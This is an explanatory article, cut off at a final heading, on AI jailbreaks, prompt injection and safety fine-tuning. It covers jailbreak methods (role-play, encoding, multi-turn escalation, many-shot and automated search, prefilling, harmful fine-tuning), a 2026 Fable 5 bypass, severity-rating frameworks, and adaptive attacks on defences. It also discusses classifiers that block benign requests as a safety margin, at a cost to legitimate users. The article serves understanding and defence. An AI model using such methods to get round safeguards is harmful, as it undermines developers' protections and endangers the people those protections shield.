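# AI jailbreaks and safety fine-tuning: whether attackers or defenders have the advantage

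## What jailbreaks and safety fine-tuning are

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets an AI model to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. The word originally meant unlocking an iPhone to run apps that Apple had not approved, and users applied it to chatbots soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Companies that build AI models give them further training, called safety fine-tuning, so that they refuse some requests, such as those for working malware or help with a biological weapon. Some users look for ways round the refusals, for reasons ranging from curiosity and irritation to crime, and developers try to block the methods those users find.

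### How a model comes to refuse

A large language model begins as a predictor of text. In pretraining, the developer adjusts billions of internal numbers, the model's parameters or weights, until the model is good at guessing the next fragment of a word in an enormous body of writing. The result can explain chemistry and write code, but it has no particular tendency to turn down a dangerous question. Developers add that tendency afterwards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), an overview of practice by an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, lists three methods, which developers usually combine:

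- In supervised fine-tuning, staff assemble examples of good answers, including refusals of dangerous requests, and train the model to imitate them.
- In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare different answers to the same question, and further training makes the preferred sort of answer more likely.
- In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another AI system does much of the rating, using principles that the developer has written down.

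A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text and normally draws from those probabilities, so safety fine-tuning changes how probable a refusal is after a given input rather than installing a fixed rule. That probability may be close to one for a blunt request like those in the training examples, but it may be far lower for the same request in an unfamiliar form. The model also keeps the knowledge needed for a harmful answer. The Frontier Model Forum describes current safety training as changing surface behaviour but not the underlying capabilities.

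An early test gives some idea of how much the training changes a model's behaviour. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 write 390 questions in 13 categories that the company's usage policy prohibited, reviewed the questions by hand, and put them to six models without any jailbreak. Dolly, which was trained without human feedback, answered 77% of the questions about illegal activity, while ChatGPT answered 5%. Vicuna was also trained without human feedback, but it answered only 7%, apparently because it had learned to refuse by imitation when its makers fine-tuned it on text from a model that was trained with human feedback. This evidence is only suggestive, because the six models also differed in size and design. ChatGPT still answered 97% of the questions about political lobbying, although the policy prohibited those too.

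### Kinds of jailbreak

Most jailbreaks present a request in a form unlike those that safety training covered. Kumari's November 2026 newspaper guide, *Explained*, describes several ways to do this by hand. In role-play, the user asks the model to answer as a character supposedly free of the usual limits. Disguise puts the request into code words, odd spellings, another language or an encoding that the model can still read. Gradual escalation starts with harmless questions and works towards the forbidden one over several turns. Microsoft researchers described one such technique, Crescendo, in 2024 and said it could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges. Long-context attacks fill the input with invented examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, which makes another compliant answer the likely continuation.

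Automated search uses a program to look for jailbreak prompts. Some programs try strings of characters, often meaningless to a human reader, and keep the changes that bring the model closer to a harmful answer. Others use a second language model to write prompts and refine them over many rounds. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) treats this method as a separate category.

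Jailbreaks also differ greatly in how much they unlock. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), by Claude's developer Anthropic, distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which release one specific behaviour, from universal ones, which release a whole class of harmful behaviours. A universal jailbreak is a single reusable technique that unlocks most harmful requests in a domain such as biology or hacking. For its public ranking, announced in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the security research nonprofit FAR.AI counts an attack as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. This cut-off is a convention, but it makes results for different models comparable. The distinction matters a lot to somebody with a long and dangerous project, because a narrow jailbreak may help with one step and leave them to find another for the next.

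Prompt injection is a different attack from jailbreaking, though people often confuse the two terms, as Willison (2024) complained. A jailbreaker is typically the user, who controls the input and wants the forbidden answer. In indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim of a third party who plants instructions in a web page, email or document. A model that retrieves this material for the user may treat the instructions as commands. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) lists data theft and unauthorised actions as possible results.

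Some authors also use the term "prompt injection" when users override the instructions of an application they are using themselves, for instance by getting a shop's support bot to recommend a competitor. *SoK: PIAtlas* (2026) classifies such cases by whether the attack overrode any instructions from an application or a user. Under this definition, a role-play prompt sent to a model that has no such instructions is purely a jailbreak, because it only has to overcome the model's safety training.

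### The layers of a deployed system

A commercial chatbot consists of more than a trained model. The term "safeguards" covers every layer meant to keep users from getting harmful output, and in a well-defended system a request reaches these layers roughly in the following order.

A request first goes through an input classifier. Classifiers are separate, usually smaller models that check inputs or outputs and block those they predict are harmful. If the request passes, it reaches the main model, which may refuse because of its safety fine-tuning. If the main model answers, an output classifier checks the text, in some systems while the model is still producing it. Monitoring comes later and covers whole conversations or accounts. Programs search the logs for patterns of misuse, and human reviewers examine what the programs flag. The developer can then end a session, ban the account or, in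 severe cases, go to the police. Some developers also limit certain capabilities to users whose identity they have verified.

Developers call this arrangement defence in depth. Anthropic explains that it combines mechanisms for its own models because each is imperfect and an attacker must get through several at once. A role-play prompt that defeats the trained refusals can still fail because the output classifier flags the answer. Monitoring may stop nothing in the first conversation, but a jailbreaker who needs hundreds of attempts risks losing the account before one succeeds. Human review is slow and requires employees to read what users wrote, so developers cannot simply extend it to everything.

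### Three levels of access

How many of these layers an attacker faces depends on what the attacker can get hold of.

Most people have access only through a chat window or an API, the interface through which other software sends requests to the model. They control little besides the input, and every layer of defense stays in place. An API usually offers more settings than a chat window, and some of them help attackers. *From Models to Services* (2026) mentions prefilling, which lets the caller write the opening words of the model's answer, as part of simple attacks that succeeded almost every time on many safety-trained models.

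A hosted fine-tuning service lets customers, including attackers, upload examples to train a private copy of a developer's model, which the developer runs on its own servers. Businesses use such services to teach a model their house style or product range. Fine-tuning can also undo the model's refusals, and according to the Frontier Model Forum, a few dozen harmful question-and-answer pairs are sometimes enough. Developers can screen customers, search the uploaded data for harmful content and test the model before and after training. But these checks can miss harmful data, and *From Models to Services* cites work in which researchers encoded such data so that it passed the provider's inspection. The altered copy never leaves the developer's servers, so the developer can still apply classifiers, keep logs and ban accounts.

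Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model and run or alter it on their own hardware. An attacker can therefore run it without safety classifiers and train it to stop refusing requests, and the developer does not see the prompts or answers. Having the weights also makes it easier to automate the search for jailbreaks, because the attacker can calculate how each small change to the input shifts the model's answer. If the developer later corrects the model, copies already downloaded do not change.

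### Attack success rate and false positives

Claims about how well safeguards work rest mostly on two measures. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests, or of attempts, on which an attack gets a harmful answer. Suppose a red team (people or programs with permission to attack a system to find its weaknesses) sends each of 50 harmful requests four times with the same jailbreak. If 20 of the 200 attempts get a harmful answer, the success rate is 10% per attempt. If those 20 successes fall on 15 different requests, the rate per request is 15 out of 50, or 30%.

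The gap widens with the number of tries. If each attempt has a 7% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), from an expert group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, similarly reported that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards around half the time when they had ten attempts. A success rate therefore means little without the number of tries it allows. It also depends on what the testers count as harmful. Shen and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the response answered the question, so they recorded a general description of a botnet, with no steps for building one, as a failure.

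When testing a defence, the choice of attacks matters as much as how the results are counted. Almost any system will look strong against old jailbreaks that its developer has already seen. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the particular defence, is a much harder test.

A false positive is a harmless request that the safeguards block. A classifier that blocks 5 out of 1,000 harmless requests has a false positive rate of 0.5%, which means 5,000 wrongful refusals a day on a service that receives a million harmless requests a day. Developers can usually lower the attack success rate by making a classifier stricter, but this increases false positives. Anthropic describes deliberately making this tradeoff with Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. It set the classifiers for hacking requests to block many requests that were probably benign, and called this extra range of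 blocked requests a safety margin. Some jailbreaks only obtain answers to requests within this margin. They count as successes against the classifier, although those answers are very unlikely to do harm.

### The cycle of attack and patch

The "Do Anything Now" (DAN) prompts were early, widely publicized role-play jailbreaks that told ChatGPT to answer as another AI, one without rules. Neowin, citing CNBC, dates the first to December 2022. Their originator, an electrical engineering student who posted on Reddit as walkerspider, told Business Insider that he got the idea while reading other users' attempts to create "evil" versions of the chatbot.

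People who discovered jailbreaks quickly shared them online. Shen and colleagues, who collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts from Reddit, Discord, websites and public datasets, first found DAN on Reddit on 8 January 2023. A month later, variants were appearing in other Reddit forums and on Discord. Most of the people sharing jailbreaks were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts in the collection that shared them, 79% shared only once, while 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. Jailbreaks were also used commercially. *From Models to Services* cites a study of 212 criminal services on underground markets, whose sellers had either jailbroken public models or used uncensored ones.

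Developers can easily detect jailbreaks that users share openly, because they can read the same forums and also have their own logs. One interviewee told Business Insider that users' examples were helping OpenAI build its guardrails. The developer then patches the known jailbreak, closing it by retraining the model or a classifier, or by adding a filter. Users then vary the prompt. Motherboard, a technology news site, reported in February 2023 that ChatGPT kept making DAN prompts ineffective and that users responded with new versions. DAN 5.0 appeared on Reddit on 4 February, and DAN 6.0 and a shorter version, "Simple DAN", followed on 7 February.

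To measure what the patches achieved, Shen and colleagues ran 55 prompts from the 11 largest families of jailbreaks, including DAN, against three dated versions of ChatGPT's underlying model. The average attack success rate was 68.5% on the March 2023 version, 67.1% on the June version and 10.3% on the November version. The share of forbidden questions that the model answered without any jailbreak hardly changed, so OpenAI's changes were aimed at the jailbreaks. The November version also refused harmless questions, such as simple sums, when they were put inside the old prompts. Shen and colleagues inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that reacted to the prompts themselves.

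Small changes of wording, some no more than random typing errors, also got past that safeguard and brought the average success rate back up to between 27% and 39%. On average, fewer than ten rewordings were enough to exceed the rate measured after the patch. The strongest prompt's success rate rose from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%.

The exploit lifetime of a jailbreak is the time from its discovery until it no longer works on the current system, and the half-life of a set of jailbreaks is the time after which half of them have stopped working. The DAN jailbreak shows that both can be hard to measure. In February 2023, users reported that some versions stopped working within days, yet most of the prompts that Shen and colleagues tried still worked on the March and June models. Perhaps OpenAI had put its early filters on the chat website and not on the API, or perhaps some users mistook a chance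 refusal for a patch. The measured lifetime also depends on what counts as the same jailbreak, since the original DAN family kept circulating, in various wordings, until October 2023.

By 2026 a small part of the cycle had moved into formal channels. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave counts OpenAI and Anthropic as the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting a jailbreak. In June of that year, researchers at Amazon found a way to make Claude Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic judged the jailbreak minor because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, but still trained a new classifier against it. The company said the patch was ready within three weeks of the model's release and blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The patch also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests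 more often than before.

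## What it would mean for one side to have the advantage

People who disagree about whether attackers or defenders are ahead are often measuring different things. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, Schneier (2026) wrote that within days someone had got round the guardrails meant to keep Claude Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. Matthias Urlichs, a reader of Schneier's security blog, thought the vast majority of users could not do the same, because the jailbreaker, Pliny the Liberator, seemed to have needed his whole collection of tricks and a great deal of experience. Both may be right, because Schneier was writing about whether a jailbreak existed and Urlichs about how hard it was to find.

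### Five measures

The word "advantage" covers at least five separate measures:

1. Existence is whether any jailbreak of the system works at all. A single example shows that one does, whereas a search that finds nothing leaves open the possibility that a better search would succeed.
2. Search cost is what an attacker spends to find a working jailbreak, in money, skilled time and banned accounts.
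3. Lifetime is how long the jailbreak keeps working.
4. Added harm is the damage an attacker can do with the jailbroken model beyond what they could do with other tools within reach, such as search engines, ordinary hacking software and other AI models.
5. Cost to legitimate users consists mainly of false positives, but also of identity checks and of features that the developer withholds.

Search cost and lifetime are best considered together. An attacker who wants uninterrupted access must find a new jailbreak whenever the developer closes the old one. If each jailbreak costs C dollars to find and lasts T days, access costs C/T dollars a day. At $5,000 each, jailbreaks that last 50 days cost the attacker $100 a day, while those that last two days cost $2,500 a day. A developer can therefore raise the attacker's costs by patching faster, even if new jailbreaks are no harder to find. This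 calculation assumes that each new jailbreak costs as much as the last, which is wrong if a small variation on the old one still works. Lifetime also hardly matters to an attacker who needs only one answer.

The cost to legitimate users belongs among the measures because a developer could otherwise win on all the rest by switching the model off.

Suppose that three specialists spend ten weeks and $60,000 looking for a jailbreak of a company's model, and find one. It gets the model to explain how one old computer virus worked, which several published analyses already do. The company notices the odd requests in its logs and closes the jailbreak after three days. Its classifier blocks one harmless request in 5,000, both before and after the patch. A headline announcing that researchers had jailbroken the model would be accurate, and the attackers are ahead on existence. The defenders lead on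 the other four measures, because the attackers paid $20,000 per day of access to information that was already public, and hardly any ordinary users noticed the defence.

If a company's classifier blocks every request that mentions computer security, perhaps nobody will ever get hacking advice from its model, but programmers will find the model useless for much of their work.

Whether the cost of a search deters an attacker also depends on who the attacker is. $60,000 will deter a bored student and most petty criminals, but it is trivial for an intelligence service. Anyone who claims that defenders lead on cost therefore needs to specify which attackers the cost keeps out.

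### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

The suspension of Fable 5 is a hard case for these measures because the US government and the developer drew nearly opposite conclusions from the same jailbreak. Anthropic released Fable 5 alongside Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted organisations for defensive security work. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. The safeguards on Fable 5 kept those abilities from the general public.

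On 12 June the US Commerce Department placed both models under export controls, which restrict who may receive or use a technology. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026), the order covered all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen staff. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening.

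The government acted after learning of the Amazon researchers' report. Fable 5 had identified software vulnerabilities and, in one case, written code that showed how to exploit one. Officials published little of their reasoning. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, summarises the concern as one of national security, since offensive hacking abilities could reach people who would misuse them. Anthropic said on the day of the order that the government's letter gave no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

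Even so, there is a reasonable case for the order. Within three days of release, researchers had found a way past the safeguards on a model as capable as Mythos 5. Someone who cannot tell whether a small gap in the safeguards leads to a larger one may want to shut everything down while experts investigate. But Willison (2026), a software developer who followed the affair on his blog, pointed to an Axios report whose unnamed sources partly blamed personality clashes between the company and the administration. The order is therefore weak evidence of how serious the jailbreak was.

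Anthropic's main reply was about how much harm the jailbreak added. It gave the same tasks to other models and reported that many less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model it tested, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. If this is right, an attacker gained almost nothing by jailbreaking Fable 5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and the outside support for it is indirect. Anthropic says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the safeguards before and after the patch and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That judgement is about the safeguards as a whole and does not confirm the comparison with weaker models.

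Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, disputed that there had been a jailbreak. Anthropic had shown her the government's report to get her opinion, and she said the company was not paying her. By her account, which Willison quotes, the researchers used code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but complied when asked to fix it. The researchers then turned the output into scripts for testing the repairs, in several steps and partly by hand. "That is not a guardrail bypass," she wrote. Programmers who defend software need a model to find a flaw, repair it and test the repair, and she argued that developers cannot remove this ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs.

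Whether this was a "jailbreak" depends on what Anthropic meant the safeguards to prevent. The model refused a request to look for vulnerabilities, then gave the researchers information about vulnerabilities after a change of wording. That looks like a bypass, and Anthropic called it one. But calling it a jailbreak establishes only that a bypass exists. Moussouris's stronger points are that the technique did little harm and that blocking it would hurt defenders, and neither depends on whether it counts as a jailbreak.

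Anthropic closed it anyway, with the classifier that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier stops a request, the user gets a notice and an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after CAISI reviewed the safeguards, as Tom's Hardware reported, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic did not say how much false positives increased, so nobody outside the company can weigh that increase against the patch's benefit.

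On the five measures, the attackers led on existence within three days. Nobody has published how much work the Amazon researchers put into the search, but a change of wording sounds easy to find. The public could use the technique for three days at most, though the suspension ended this period, not a patch. The best available evidence suggests that the added harm was slight. Legitimate users lost the model for about two and a half weeks and then got back a version that refused more of their work. No jailbreak of Fable 5 could work while the model was unavailable, so a count of working jailbreaks is a poor measure of success.

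### The safety margin and three kinds of jailbreak

Anthropic put the Amazon technique in the mildest of three classes, for reasons that depend on how it sets its classifiers. In July 2026 it published the four categories that the classifiers are meant to sort hacking-related requests into. Prohibited uses include writing ransomware and sabotaging power or water supplies. High-risk dual uses are things that both criminals and security professionals do, such as breaking into a network, writing exploits, or finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss. Low-risk dual uses include finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. Benign uses include debugging and repairing known flaws.

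The classifiers for Fable 5 are meant to block all prohibited and high-risk uses. The safety margin covers a large fraction of low-risk uses and some benign requests, and Anthropic made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

As a simplified example, suppose the classifier scores each request from 0 to 100, and truly harmful requests score above 70. A developer that blocks everything above 70 has no margin. If a disguise lowers every score by 20 points, a harmful request that would have scored 80 scores 60 and gets through. If the developer blocks everything above 40 instead, it still blocks that disguised request. The disguise now works only for requests that would have scored between 40 and 60, which are probably harmless. In exchange, the developer turns away every honest user whose request scores between 40 and 70.

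The disguise in this example is what Anthropic calls a minor jailbreak. It gets requests into the safety margin, or sometimes into ambiguous territory beyond it, but does not reach the behaviour the developer most wants to prevent. A narrow harmful jailbreak would take one kind of dangerous request from 80 to below 40. Anthropic considers most of these low to moderate in severity, because the attacker can do only one thing with them. A universal jailbreak would do the same for nearly every dangerous request in the domain. At the end of June, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes an independent search that also found none.

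The jailbreak in the Amazon report fits badly into the minor class in one respect. Fable 5 wrote code that demonstrated an exploit, although Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk dual use and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Anthropic calls the jailbreak minor because other models could write the same code. That reason concerns added harm, but the three classes are supposed to describe which behaviours a jailbreak unlocks. Moussouris's account may reduce the contradiction, since a script that tests a repair often has to attempt the attack. Even so, a jailbreak with minor effects can still unlock something the developer meant to block.

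Gleave also warns against dismissing narrow jailbreaks, which he considers dangerous when they target high-risk domains. An attacker who already has most of the skills for an attack may need help with only one step.

A wide safety margin also inflates the count of publicly reported jailbreaks. When a classifier blocks more harmless requests, there are more ways to get a blocked request answered, and a researcher can report each of them as a jailbreak. A developer that becomes more cautious may therefore see reported jailbreaks rise while the harm they allow falls.

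### The Frontier Model Forum's rating framework

After the suspension, Anthropic complained that developers had no agreed standard for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first and that governments had none for deciding when to act. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76*, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners in late June at the government's request, reportedly because of similar concerns about hacking. Anthropic began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Fortune (2026) reported that they also planned a shared playbook for responding to jailbreaks.

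Anthropic's July draft had five levels of Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), from CJS-0 to CJS-4. Each level was meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. Assessors would add up scores on four scales to get a provisional level, which they could raise at their discretion but not lower. If a jailbreak gave an attacker no new capability, scoring would stop at CJS-0.

The Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026 and invited comments until 21 December. It applies to successful jailbreaks of cybersecurity safeguards. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, likens it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rank flaws in ordinary software. Assessors give a jailbreak a score from 0 to 3 on each of four dimensions:

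- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what they could already do.
- Capability scope is how broad or powerful the unlocked capability is.
- Ease of deployment is how easily somebody can use the jailbreak in practice.
- Ease of discovery is how easily other people can find and reproduce it.

Capability gain and scope describe how severe the consequences could be, and the two measures of ease describe how likely misuse is. Capability gain counts more than the other dimensions because it sets a minimum and maximum for the overall rating. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new cannot be rated high just because anyone can use it, and one that gives them a great deal cannot be rated low just because it is hard to find.

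The baseline for capability gain moves as other tools improve. Anthropic illustrated this in July with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used software. If somebody had jailbroken a model that month and used it to discover the flaw when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. The same behaviour from a jailbroken model today would score zero, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

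For comparison with the Fable 5 bypass, imagine that a private team finds a universal jailbreak after four months of work and tells nobody. In most kinds of software, the jailbreak gets a leading model to discover and exploit flaws that no other available tool can find, and it usually works on the first attempt. The scores below are illustrations and do not come from the Forum or any developer.

| Dimension | Fable 5 bypass of June 2026 | Constructed universal jailbreak |
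|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0: weaker models did the same in Anthropic's tests | 3: no other available tool can do it |
| Capability scope | 1: some vulnerabilities and one exploit demonstration | 3: most hacking requests |
| Ease of deployment | 1: the researchers needed several manual steps | 3: it usually works on the first attempt |
| Ease of discovery | 3: it resembled an ordinary programming request | 0: it took months to find and remains secret |

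A plain sum would give the Fable 5 bypass 5 points out of 12 and the universal jailbreak 9, making the bypass look more than half as serious. The limits set by capability gain make the difference between their ratings much larger. The bypass stays at the low end however easy it is to discover, while the universal jailbreak stays at the high end despite its secrecy. The universal jailbreak's score for ease of discovery would rise from 0 to 3 as soon as somebody posted it on a public forum.

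The low rating for the Fable 5 bypass depends almost entirely on the zero for capability gain. If independent testers showed that the technique also found vulnerabilities that weaker models miss, that score might rise to 1 or 2, and the other three scores would begin to matter. An agreed scale might have shortened the dispute in June, because both sides would have known to start by giving the same code to weaker models and comparing the results. It probably would not have prevented the dispute, since Anthropic and the government could still have disagreed about the score.

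### What the ratings leave out

The framework rates one jailbreak at a time. Low ratings for all known jailbreaks don't show how many others exist or how hard it would be to find a serious one. Ease of discovery comes closest to measuring that difficulty, but it measures how easily other people can obtain a particular technique. Its score rises when the discoverer publishes the jailbreak, even though publication doesn't change how hard it was to find.

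None of the four dimensions covers how long a jailbreak will keep working either. Two jailbreaks could get identical scores even if the developer can fix one in a day and has no idea how to fix the other. Anthropic's July draft dealt with this outside its four scales by letting assessors raise the level when no fix was likely soon. They could also raise it when several jailbreaks were worse together than separately, which matters because an attacker may be able to use a different narrow jailbreak for each stage of an attack.

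A rating also leaves out how much a patch hinders legitimate users, so a developer cannot judge from the rating alone whether the patch is worthwhile. If the capability gain in the Amazon case was zero, the new classifier made Fable 5 a worse programming tool and prevented almost no harm. Anthropic may still have been right to install it if the alternative was a longer suspension, but avoiding that suspension would be a political benefit rather than a gain in security.

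The harm a jailbreak does can depend more on where the model is used than on the technique. Kumari reports Microsoft's view that the severity of an incident depends on its consequences, such as whether somebody gained unauthorised access or set off automated actions. A jailbreak that produces an unpleasant paragraph in a chat window could do far more damage in a system that can read a company's files and run commands. A single severity rating for a technique will therefore be too high for some customers and too low for others.

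Finally, capability gain depends on how well other developers protect their models. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models, and one model's safeguards are easy to defeat. A new jailbreak of the better-protected model then scores close to zero, because an attacker could get the same help from the other model. That score is a fair measure of what the new jailbreak adds, but the attacker can still get the help they want. If both companies have weak safeguards, each can point to the other's model to show that its own jailbreaks add very little.

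## Whether some jailbreak must always exist

The case for attackers is strongest on the question of whether some jailbreak must always exist. *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes*, a Quanta Magazine article from December 2025, claims in its title that one must. There is also a more informal argument for this conclusion. A developer has to build safeguards before it knows which attacks they will face, and attackers then study the safeguards and adapt. The developer must prevent harmful answers to every possible input, while an attacker needs only one input that works. Since there are far too many inputs to check, the developer will almost certainly miss some. Each step is roughly right about a fixed defence but has exceptions, some of which matter a lot for models that run on a developer's own servers.

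### The attacker moves second

Developers have to finish a model before outsiders can attack it, so attackers can experiment on the finished system before they settle on a method. Moving second gives attackers an advantage, as it would in rock, paper, scissors, where a player who could wait to see the other's hand would win every round.

The attacker moves second in a laboratory test of a fixed defence, but in a running service the two sides take turns. A company that hosts its own model can change the safeguards after an attack, and the attacker then faces a defence they have not studied. A developer that has published the weights cannot do this for copies that people have already downloaded.

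Attackers also need information to adapt. Someone typing into a chat window sees answers and refusals but not the safeguards behind them. Adaptation can also be too narrow. *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution* (2026) points out that a defender who trains against one attack can overfit to it and remain fragile against others, and that the same is true of an attacker who trains against one defence.

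In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 defences of four kinds, using attacks adapted to each defence. The 14 researchers included several from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The original evaluations had mostly used collections of old attacks or weak automated searches, and most had reported attack success rates near zero. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The table gives one defence of each kind as an example.

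| Kind of defence | How it works | Example | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Extra instructions tell the model which text to trust | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% |
| Training | Fine-tuning on examples of attacks | MetaSecAlign | 2% | 96% |
| Filtering | A separate detector flags suspicious text | PIGuard | 0% | 71% |
| Secret knowledge | A hidden check tests whether outside text has changed what the model does | MELON | 0% | 89% |

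The 2% rate for MetaSecAlign comes from its developers. Nasr and colleagues measured the other fixed-attack rates themselves, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model.

Ten of the 12 defences, including all four examples, were meant to protect against prompt injection, and only two were meant to stop jailbreaks. RPO, which adds an optimised instruction to the prompt, failed on 96% or 98% of harmful requests, depending on the attack. Circuit Breakers, a training method, failed on all of them. Two defences are a small sample, and neither was combined with the monitoring and account bans of a commercial service.

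Keeping the defence secret helped only a little. MELON relies partly on a prompt that the attacker is not supposed to know. When MELON protected Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, attacks succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% with full knowledge.

Nasr and colleagues assumed attackers with plenty of computing power and did not set out to measure how hard each defence was to break, but their results give some indication. Successful automated searches against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini took a median of 58 queries with no added defence and 110 with MELON. In a competition with $20,000 in prizes, more than 500 people together beat every challenge, but most of their attempts failed. Fewer than 1% of submissions succeeded when Spotlighting protected GPT-5 Mini, so a defence can stop nearly every attempt and still count as broken. Some defences also made models less useful to legitimate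 users. PIGuard, the most resistant of the filters, cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

Nasr and colleagues want developers to stop relying on known attacks when they evaluate their defences, and instead to try as hard as possible to break them, using people as well as programs. They also want developers to make it easy for outsiders to do the same.

Some prompt-injection defences decide which actions to take before reading any outside text, so instructions planted in that text cannot add new actions. The study excluded these defences because attacks were bound to fail in most of its test scenarios. This approach works only for a limited set of tasks, but it is an exception to the idea that attackers always get through. It would be hard to apply to jailbreaks, because the suspicious text is the user's own request, which the model has to read to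 do anything.

### One gap among too many inputs

The number of gaps an attacker needs depends on the system. Against layered safeguards, a single input has to get past every layer. If each of three layers independently stopped 90% of attacks, only one attack in 1,000 would succeed. Real layers are probably not independent, since a disguise that works on one language model may well work on another. Nasr and colleagues combined several detectors and still got through. But a gap may be of little use to an attacker if it allows only a narrow jailbreak.

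A developer can check a model's answers instead of trying to recognise every harmful input, but *LLM Censorship* (2023) identifies two limits to this approach. Whether a text has a forbidden meaning can be undecidable, meaning no program can judge every case correctly. A user can also combine several permitted answers into a forbidden one.

Undecidability is the weaker objection to filtering. A filter that refuses whenever the verdict is uncertain does not have to be right in every case, although it will refuse some legitimate requests. Attackers who combine harmless answers are a more practical problem, because the filter has no reason to block any single answer. But they must know which pieces to ask for and how to assemble them, which may be much of the expertise they hoped to get from the model.

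There are too many possible inputs to check one by one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, there are 10¹⁰⁰ inputs of just 20 fragments, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But a proof can cover cases that nobody has checked, just as we can prove that the sum of any two even numbers is even without trying every pair. Researchers have proved similarly general guarantees for a few defences.

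*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) contains such a proof for SmoothLLM, a defence that makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and follows the majority of the model's responses. The proof covers attacks that append a string of characters to a harmful request, and it assumes that the string stops working once at least k of its characters change. Let p be the probability that a random copy has at least k changes to the string. With N copies, the probability that the defence holds is the sum of C(N, t) pᵗ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵗ for t from N/2, rounded up, to N, where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N.

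If p is 0.8 and there are 11 copies, the probability that at least six of them defeat the attack is about 98.8%. This result applies to every string of the given length that satisfies the assumption, including strings nobody has written yet. A role-play story in ordinary English is not covered, because it probably still works with a few typos.

### Problems that are hard to define and measure

A guarantee like SmoothLLM's requires a precise description of the attack, and nobody has one for jailbreaks in general. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts jailbreaks with an older problem, in which attackers alter a picture slightly so that a program misclassifies it. Researchers could specify that problem exactly. The attacker could change each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255, and succeeded if the program gave the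 wrong label. Even so, the field worked on the problem for a decade without finding a reliable defence.

Jailbreaks have no comparable limit, because any input counts if it produces a harmful answer. "Harmful" has no formal definition either, and people without training find it difficult to tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. Testers often have another language model judge the answers, and many of these judges count anything other than a refusal as a success for the attacker. A developer could also use the same judge as its output filter, which would block every answer the judge counts as harmful. The defence would then get a perfect score even if the judge missed half of the harmful answers.

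It isn't always clear what should count as an attack. For example, if a user supplies dangerous text and asks the model to repeat it, the output is harmful but the user learns nothing new. Rando and colleagues add that companies update their models without announcing it, so other researchers often can't repeat a test on the same system.

These difficulties prevent developers from showing that a model is secure, and they leave critics without a reliable way to show that nothing has improved. In *Position* (2025), a longer version of the paper, Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may generally be harder to attack. They think this is progress in the average case, but that security in the worst case has barely improved. If a developer reduces the share of attacks that work from 20% to 1%, most people who try a jailbreak will fail, which is a large improvement for the developer, but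 working jailbreaks still exist.

### What the theorems prove

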